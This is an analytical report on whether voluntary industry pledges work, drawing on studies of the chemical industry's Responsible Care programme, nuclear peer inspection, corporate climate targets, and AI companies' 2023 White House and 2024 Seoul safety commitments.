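The calculation leaves out other reasons companies may behave better. Managers may sincerely want to prevent the harm, or feel bound by a promise whether or not anyone is watching. Employees also tend to learn of a broken promise well before the public does. If replacing engineers who resign in protest would cost $60 million, the company bears that cost even if outsiders never find out. At a 10% chance of detection, its expected loss rises to $110 million, enough to make it keep its word. Some precautions also protect the company itself, such as those that prevent explosions at its own factory.

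The calculation also leaves out what a company gains by making the promise. If the announcement earns the company goodwill worth $40 million, it may keep most of that goodwill after quietly dropping the precaution. A company that expects this has a reason to make promises it does not intend to keep.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for people who lived near a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little for its reputation by improving alone.

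The American chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme was a form of self-regulation, in which companies or their trade bodies write and enforce their own rules. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged only in industries that the public and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care.

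Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, emergency planning and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They specified what companies should set up, but not the results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company chose its own targets, much as AI developers now choose the thresholds in their safety frameworks.

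Enforcement was weak. Every year companies graded their own progress and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association, and nobody outside had to check them. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was antitrust law, which often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

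Some scholars thought the programme could work anyway. Executives who met regularly might shame those whose companies lagged, new norms might develop inside companies, and engineers might learn better methods from one another. Others expected companies to adopt the codes on paper and do little else. Membership could even reduce the pressure to improve, since a company accused of negligence could point out that it followed accepted industry practice.

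### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

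The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate. A company counted as improving if its plants became cleaner relative to similar plants.

Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The company-level gap was 0.045 a year, on a scale where one unit is roughly a standard deviation in emissions among comparable plants. The gap was small but unlikely to be due to chance. It stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, but few companies did either in those years, so this stricter test had little data. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that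 the programme made members' performance worse, and more confident that it had not improved it.

The industry's overall toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1989, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points compared with the previous three years, while members' rate rose by about 2 points. The programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. King and Lenox also raise the possibility that members had reported their emissions more fully from the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

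Companies choose whether to join, so comparisons between members and non-members are hard to interpret. The programme will look worse than it is if companies that struggle to cut pollution join to learn from others, and better than it is if companies that were going to cut pollution anyway join for the publicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this distortion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001.

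They looked for facts that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. An earlier version of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper for Dow. But that pressure should not change what a Dow plant emits in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plants of such companies pollute more or less than similar plants elsewhere, the programme is a plausible cause.

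Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The method assumes that companies do not apply what they learn at one plant to another, for example that Dow does not use in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. If they did, the programme would look better than it was, so this kind of learning cannot explain the estimated increase in pollution.

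The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The earlier version of the study, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction on average, and some of its methods showed an increase of 7% to 9%. Neither version found that the programme lowered members' pollution overall.

### Why weak programmes attract worse performers

A pledge that nobody checks can appeal most to the companies with the worst records. Economists call this adverse selection, a term they also use when people who expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy health insurance. Suppose joining costs $1 million in paperwork and improves a company's standing with customers and courts, which is worth $2 million to a clean company and $10 million to a dirty one. Both will join, but the dirty company gains nine times as much. If membership instead required real cuts in pollution that would cost the dirty company $15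 million, it would stay out, and outsiders could learn something from the list of members.

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, describes a second danger, which economists call moral hazard. A company may join in good faith and then let its standards slip because membership protects it from criticism. If many members do this, the accepted standard of good practice can also decline.

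Membership of Responsible Care partly fits this account. King and Lenox found that members in 1990 polluted more than other companies of similar size in the same lines of business, and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. But many of these companies had belonged to the trade association before it adopted the programme, so they had not necessarily joined to hide their records. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, and they too were dirtier than those that stayed out. But companies that left were also relatively dirty, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to protect their reputations.

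Large companies and companies with well-known brands were also more likely to be members, presumably because another Bhopal would have harmed them more. A weak programme can therefore attract both companies that want to raise standards and companies that want protection from criticism, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from the membership list.

### Fewer accidents, and audits that changed little

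Responsible Care appears to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of 2,963 plants, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme gave an estimate less than a quarter as large, at 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

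One likely reason the programme reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its own workers and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm neighbours who may never notice them. In terms of the earlier calculation, preventing accidents costs the company less on balance, and failing to prevent them is much easier to detect. If this is right, a company's record on safety promises that protect its own business is a poor guide to how it will treat promises that protect only others.

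In reply to critics, an industry representative said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification (The Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the association introduced a voluntary peer review in 1996 and required third-party audits from 2005. The peer review looked at members' management systems but did not measure emissions or identify violations of the law. For the audits, independent auditors checked whether each member did what it said, and had to visit its headquarters and some of its plants. Members had to renew their certificates every three years.

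This change let researchers test whether outside audits make a voluntary programme work. They compared how members' plants changed after 2005 with how other chemical plants changed over the same years, so that new technology or a recession affecting both groups would not distort the result. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

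Normal variation in plant emissions could have hidden a small benefit from the audits, but these results still give reason to doubt that audits alone can make a weak pledge effective. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They did not require its emissions to fall by any particular amount, so a company with modest goals and good records could pass.

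By 2002, laws and regulations also covered 75% of the activities in the original codes, up from 13% in 1988, according to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues. Members were therefore promising mostly what the law already required of every chemical company, so the audits could add less. The codes' content survived in law despite their weak enforcement, although nobody has shown that the programme caused legislators to adopt it.

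### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Like the chemical companies, the operators shared a reputation. A second serious accident at any plant could have led the public to demand that every plant close, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

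INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff, including people from other operators, to inspect each plant. It rates the plant's performance and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a poorly run plant has to face peers who know about it and who would suffer from an accident there. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A chemical company in the 1990s, by contrast, graded itself and could hide a plant's poor performance from competitors.

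INPO also has a powerful regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses every American reactor and can shut one down. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO did not need to punish the operator itself, and so avoided the antitrust problem that hampered the chemical association.

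All three parts of the calculation favoured nuclear operators keeping their promises. In the earlier example, the company would break its promise if the chance of detection was 10%. If regular inspections raised that chance to 80%, the expected loss would be $400 million, four times the cost of the precaution. A loss on this scale is realistic, because shutting down a reactor can easily cost its owner hundreds of millions of dollars. Government regulation of electricity also reduced competition among the operators, so they risked less by spending more on safety.

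Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed history of one industry, which can show how inspections and peer pressure changed managers' behaviour but not how many accidents INPO prevented. A comparison like the ones in the chemical industry would need operators outside the programme, and there were none. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly every company joins at the same time. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can say with confidence how much of the improvement the NRC would have achieved alone.

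INPO does not publish its ratings. Operators may speak more openly to inspectors knowing that reporters and lawyers will not read the results. But residents near a plant cannot check the system and have to trust INPO to tell the regulator when something is badly wrong, as it did in the two cases that King and Lenox mention.

### What happened to companies' climate targets

Companies that set climate targets had no equivalent of INPO to inspect them and, in most cases, no law that required them to succeed. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020, using their reports to CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which runs the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures. The study included only targets that lasted more than three years and covered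 at least 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

| Outcome by 2021 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% |

Most of the companies met their targets, which is evidence against the view that corporate promises are worthless. It is weaker evidence that the promises changed anything, because the companies reported their own success and some might have cut their emissions as much without a target, for example because renewable power became cheaper. The companies were also more valuable and had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP. The studies of Responsible Care compared members with similar companies that had promised nothing, but the 61% figure is not based on such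 a comparison.

Companies stopped mentioning nearly four times as many climate targets as they openly missed. The airline Finnair had a target for 2020 but did not mention it in that year's financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

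Some companies may have had good reasons to replace an old target, such as a decision to aim higher. To check, Jiang and colleagues used the reported emissions of companies that had dropped a target for a fixed cut in total emissions, and calculated that about 63% would have missed it. If the same was true of all 320 companies, the real number of failures was about 290, or 28% of the total, rather than the 8.5% that admitted missing their targets. The pandemic explains little of this, because only 15% of the disappearances occurred in 2020.

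Companies that openly missed their targets seldom drew attention to it. Of the 78 sustainability reports the researchers found from these companies, 26 acknowledged the failure and only 16 used plain words such as "missed". The twelve companies that issued press releases about the outcome of their targets had all met them. The press covered three of the 88 failures, and the researchers found no coverage of the targets that had disappeared.

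They found that companies that missed their targets saw no significant change in their share price, the tone of news coverage about their environmental record, their environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Announcing the targets, however, had improved both news coverage and ratings. If breaking a promise brings almost no loss, a company that cares only about money has no reason to spend anything on keeping it, even if it is certain to be caught.

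The press covered three of the failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. After headlines about the missed targets, Kraft Heinz shares did about 5.8% worse than expected over roughly two weeks of trading, and FedEx shares about 4.2% worse. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and other news may have moved the shares. But they suggest that publicity about a missed target can lower a company's share price, and that this may hurt the companies that report their failures honestly. FedEx's openness was also useful to others. The company explained that it could not obtain enough sustainable aviation fuel, and trade publications then examined the shortage, which would also affect other companies with similar targets.

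Targets disappeared more often in countries that required companies to publish environmental information than in countries that did not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that where companies face more pressure to succeed, quietly dropping a target may be less damaging than visibly missing it. Companies can still do this under a law that makes them report their current emissions, unless it also makes them report on the targets they set earlier. Fewer targets disappeared in countries with greater press freedom and among companies whose emissions received more news coverage.

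The researchers also found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. They suggest this may be a sign that companies learned from the lack of consequences and began making promises they might not intend to keep. If so, adverse selection affected climate pledges as well as the chemical industry's codes.

### How regulators affect voluntary promises

Industries make pledges partly because they face the threat of regulation, and enforcement also affects whether companies carry them out. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to policing their own compliance. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit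 threat of punishment.

Close surveillance and explicit threats both make breaking the rules more dangerous, but they may affect a company's motives differently, which could explain why these findings seem to conflict. A company that volunteers to escape a threatened penalty has what it wanted as soon as the regulator drops the threat. One that volunteers without such a threat is more likely to have managers who believe in the commitment, and regular inspections help those managers justify its cost to colleagues. The simple calculation leaves out this difference because it treats every increase in the expected loss as equally useful.

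Short and Toffel also found that plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. They concluded that self-regulation can build on the motives of companies that already want to comply, but cannot replace inspections and penalties. Other research on self-policing supports this conclusion, because it shows that companies that regulators have recently inspected or prosecuted are more likely to report their own undetected violations.

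Andrew King later reached a similar view of voluntary programmes in general. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. They also need a clear and impartial way to judge compliance, often outside auditors, and a forum in which members can change the rules as problems emerge. The later studies of Responsible Care suggest that these features depend on one another, since its members had auditors after 2005 but the auditors had no emissions target to judge them against.

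### How far the comparison with AI holds

The chemical studies were possible because factories emit measurable amounts of pollution every year. The catastrophic harms that AI developers promise to prevent have not yet occurred, and a company that neglects its safety promises may go years without a disaster. Researchers can check whether a developer did what it promised, such as running a test before a release, but not whether the promise made a catastrophe less likely. Severe reactor accidents are also too rare to serve as a regular measure of safety, so INPO's inspectors look at how people run the plant. But they can draw on decades of experience with similar reactors, while AI developers are still working out which practices make a powerful model safe.

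King and Lenox studied about 1,500 companies, most of them outside the programme. A similar statistical comparison is almost impossible for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of leading developers and most have made similar pledges. But a small industry can be easier to regulate from within. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a large company in a small group may gain so much from a shared benefit that it will pay for it even if others do not. Each developer also has only a few rivals to watch. American nuclear operators also benefited from being few in number, but they faced far less competition than AI developers do. A nuclear operator that stopped to fix a fault did not risk losing its market to a faster rival.

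AI also has no agreed measure of safety. Environmental researchers can measure emissions in pounds or tonnes and add them up across companies. Two AI developers may use different definitions of a dangerous capability, different tests for it and different thresholds, so an outsider cannot easily tell which is safer, or whether either has improved since last year. A developer can also rewrite a threshold before its model reaches it, much as Finnair replaced its 2020 target with later ones.

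The older cases may be too pessimistic a guide to AI pledges because leading AI developers face more public scrutiny. Most of the companies in the climate study attracted little attention when their targets expired. The leading AI developers are among the most closely watched companies in the world, and reporters, researchers and former employees compare their conduct with their published promises. This scrutiny makes it much harder for a developer to quietly drop a public commitment, such as a promise to publish a safety framework by a certain date. It helps less with promises about work that only insiders can see, such as how much computing power a company devotes to safety research.

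## What sixteen companies did about their 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities, guard the models' weights against theft and publish reports on what the models could do. Nine more companies made much the same promises over the following year. Outsiders could check whether a company published a report but not how well it guarded its weights, and the White House set up no body to check. In 2025, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford searched the companies' own publications for evidence that they had kept their promises.

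### Three rounds of signatures

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed last, in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

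The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight commitments. On safety, companies promised to "red-team" their models (deliberately attack them to find faults) and to share information about dangers with one another and with governments. On security, they promised to protect unreleased weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. On trust, they promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on significant new models, prioritise research on risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

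The red-teaming had to give significant attention to five areas: chemical, biological and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools and physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and bias. But no company promised to hold back a model that did badly in these tests. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), pointed out that the announcement contained no principles for deciding when to release a model and did not address open-sourcing. A developer could find a serious fault in testing, report it, release the model anyway and still keep all eight commitments.

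In July 2023, the promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose best model trailed GPT-4 could improve it for a year without the promises applying to any of its releases. In September the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model that the company itself had produced, so a company behind the frontier was covered whenever it surpassed its own best model. The new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), also recognised that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, although all the signers still made essentially the same eight commitments.

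In its public summary, the administration said users would know when content is AI-generated, but the July text of the commitments covers only audio and visual content and exempts the default voices of AI assistants.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the Biden administration called them a bridge to government action. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not cancel the companies' promises. Nobody is responsible for deciding when a new law is similar enough to replace one of them. A company could argue today that SB 53 has replaced its promise to publish reports, but it could hardly argue this about its promise to reward people for finding flaws, which SB 53 does not require. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the first announcement that the commitments did not specify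 who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### How the researchers scored the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording and scored 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 judgments. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and its overall score was the share of the 30 points it earned.

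The researchers used only evidence they had gathered by 31 December 2024. They read the companies' technical reports, system cards, blog posts and policies, and used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. When an indicator was about a specific model, they assessed the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Meta's Llama 3.3.

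Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs using the same documents. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the other 117. Two people awarding points at random to about half of the pairs would agree roughly 50% of the time, so the researchers' agreement was much higher than chance, but about a quarter of the judgments were still open to dispute.

For example, the researchers scored the commitment to protect model weights on three indicators: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the weights to staff who need it. Anthropic earned the first point by describing specific controls, such as requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions. It earned the second by mentioning an insider risk programme in its safety framework. It missed the third because it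 discussed tools for managing access in the framework without specifically stating that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67%.

OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67%, while Amazon and Google earned one point each. Meta had announced plans to detect insider threats but offered no evidence that it had begun, so it scored zero. Inflection limited access to its data and code but did not mention weights, and also scored zero. In all, the sixteen companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, an average of 17%, and eleven earned none.

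These figures count Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero. The researchers' detailed scoring sheet instead gives Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it was not a frontier developer. The higher score does not reflect any additional disclosure about protecting weights. Using it raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

### Which promises left the most evidence

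The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the first seven companies had 17 months. OpenAI and Anthropic differ by a single indicator, which is too little to rank one above the other given how often the scorers disagreed.

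| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

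The top score is partly an artefact, because the researchers gave all four points by default to the eight companies that had no flagship model producing audio or images. Apple, which did have such models, earned four points in the entire study. The eight companies with such models still averaged about 84% on this commitment, so the result does not depend on the default points. Those points do affect the overall average slightly. Without them and Palantir's three, the companies earned about half of the points still available.

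The overall score also counts every indicator equally, although a stolen model could do far more harm than a missing description of appropriate uses. Public reporting has seven indicators and model weight security has three, so Meta could score 67% overall while earning no points for protecting its weights.

The public reporting results suggest that companies publish most readily what helps them sell. All 16 described what their models could do, and 15 described inappropriate uses. Only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, and only five reported adversarial testing results. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information about dangers with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release.

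The six highest scores all belonged to members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association for frontier AI safety. Its members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself accounts for 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two indicators on information sharing.

The first seven companies to sign also scored higher, averaging 69% against 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. But six of the first seven were the Forum's members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early mattered less than being a large developer or belonging to the Forum.

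### An undisclosed act and a broken promise

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its word. A company could have an excellent programme for detecting insider threats and keep it secret to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing everything about security could weaken it. They also point out that for each point on weight security, at least one company disclosed enough to earn it, so the others could probably reveal more without much danger.

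A zero is more serious where the company had promised to publish. If a developer promises a report on each significant new model and publishes none, that can itself break the commitment. The researchers treat public reporting as the only commitment to publish, but the July text also commits companies to disclosing their red-teaming procedures in the same reports, so failing to disclose those counts against them too. These two commitments account for 71 of the study's 224 zeros, a little under a third. Most of the others concern work that no company had promised to describe.

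Even some of those 71 may not be breaches. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point because it gave no evidence that the exercises covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Microsoft lost the point for safety evaluations because its report on Phi-4 included no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Phi-4 is a small model and arguably not "overall more powerful" than GPT-4, so Microsoft's promise may not have covered it. Companies had also reserved the right to withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish. The researchers may also have missed documents that companies had deleted or placed deep in their websites.

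Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review found a similar pattern when she asked the first seven signers in 2024 what they had done. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the answers gave evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, public reporting and rewards for outsiders. The companies chose what to tell Heikkilä just as they chose what to publish, so their answers are only partly independent confirmation.

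### What a point leaves open

The points can also be misleading, because a company may have earned one for something it was already doing. Meta received two points for a climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University and a course developed with Georgia Tech, but the researchers cite documents for both from 2022, the year before Meta signed. The source for Salesforce's point on protecting children is from 2019. Every company would probably have advertised its models' abilities even if the White House hadn't asked.

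Wang and colleagues scored only companies that signed, and only once, so their study doesn't measure what those companies would have done without the commitments. The studies of Responsible Care, by contrast, had non-members for comparison. Applying the same scoring to the documents that existed in June 2023, and to those of AI companies that never signed, would give a much better idea of whether the commitments changed anything.

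A point is also weak evidence of the quality of the work. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a 2024 news report, cites a Washington Post article that said OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. The scoring method excluded news reports, so such evidence could not lower OpenAI's score. The method also gave companies credit for good steps even when their other actions worked against the same goal. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

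Vague wording made even simple promises hard to judge. According to Transformer, OpenAI's scheme for rewarding people who report flaws excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment because it had expanded the scheme to include them. OpenAI may have changed the rules between the two assessments, or the assessors may have read them differently. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that a scheme that excluded many kinds of model flaws would arguably still comply. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

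Others interviewed for the same article considered the commitments a good first step, because companies could act faster than legislators and try out practices that might later become law. The study gives this view some support. Although the average across the 16 very different companies was low, several leading developers did publish safety evaluations and open their models to outside testers. The study cannot show that the White House commitments caused them to do so.

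All the scores describe the end of 2024. The flagship models they cover are several generations old, and some large developers now have to publish safety information under SB 53. Newer assessments, such as the AI Safety Index, use different criteria, so their grades cannot be used to update these percentages.

### Writing commitments that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. The 2023 commitments include a "robust" programme against insider threats, but people could reasonably disagree about whether a company has one. There would be much less room for disagreement if companies promised to log every access to the weights and have an outside firm test the controls once a year. But companies may refuse to sign something so exact, or may commit to a practice that soon becomes outdated.

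They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company. Protecting the weights of frontier models is urgent for OpenAI but an odd task for a company that mainly builds software around other developers' models. Governments could write separate commitments for each company or for each role in the industry. The White House did some of this in 2024, when it obtained commitments against sexual abuse imagery that gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks suited to their platforms. Better targeting would also make average scores more informative, since researchers would not have to give companies points for promises that do not apply to them.

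Finally, the researchers recommend that the public be able to verify what companies have done. Six months after signing, a company could publish a report that lists its actions under each commitment and explains what it changed. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its promises, which the researchers praised without endorsing every claim on it. They disagreed with some other companies' accounts. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

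A company's report on itself is therefore useful mainly if it contains evidence that others can test. Self-grading did little to improve the chemical companies in Responsible Care. Evidence about how a company protects its model weights is harder to publish, because details that would convince the public might also help a thief. An AI developer could let an outside auditor inspect its controls confidentially, as the nuclear industry does, and publish only whether the company had kept its promise. The White House returned to outside audits in its 2026 accord with developers.

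## The 2024 Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks

Under the White House commitments, a company could release a model that had done badly in its safety tests. Ten months later, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies went further at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the British and South Korean governments. They promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish these policies as safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

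The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, the American startup Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, days before the frameworks were due.

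### How the promise was supposed to work

The full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) has eight numbered commitments. Under the first four, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explains how it will keep risks below them, and describes what it will do if a model reaches them.

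Suppose a company sets its threshold as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a known chemical weapon, and its tests show that a new model can do this. The company may still release the model if it adds safeguards, such as filters that block the dangerous answers, and concludes that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, the company has promised not to release the model and, if necessary, to stop developing it.

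The company makes every judgment in this procedure, including whether its own safeguards are adequate, but the text puts some limits on its discretion. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, explain how it chose its thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also define the thresholds clearly enough to assess whether a model has crossed them.

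The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share that information with their home governments as appropriate. They must explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess their models. They also reaffirmed most of what some of them had promised the White House, including public reports on what their models can and cannot do.

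Two provisions limit the promise. It covers only "frontier" models, which match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a company that has fallen behind may have no model it applies to. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops if they announce the change and give their reasons, so a company that did both could arguably comply even if it raised a threshold just before its model reached it.

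Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, predicted in the British government's announcement that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The public could do so only if the companies published their frameworks and made them specific enough to check.

### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, tracks the frameworks. The table combines the lists in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which were current in late 2025.

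| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

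Twelve of the twenty signers published a framework for severe risks. Some did so well before they had to, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four by September 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote theirs before the Seoul summit, so those frameworks are weak evidence that the commitments changed anything. The frameworks that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft published shortly before the Paris summit are better evidence.

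The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signers nine days after the 10 February 2025 deadline. It found that ten had not fully kept the promise. Six received an F, which matches the number of original signers without a framework for severe risks. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. Meta was among the ten despite having published a framework, because the group also judged whether each framework contained everything the companies had promised.

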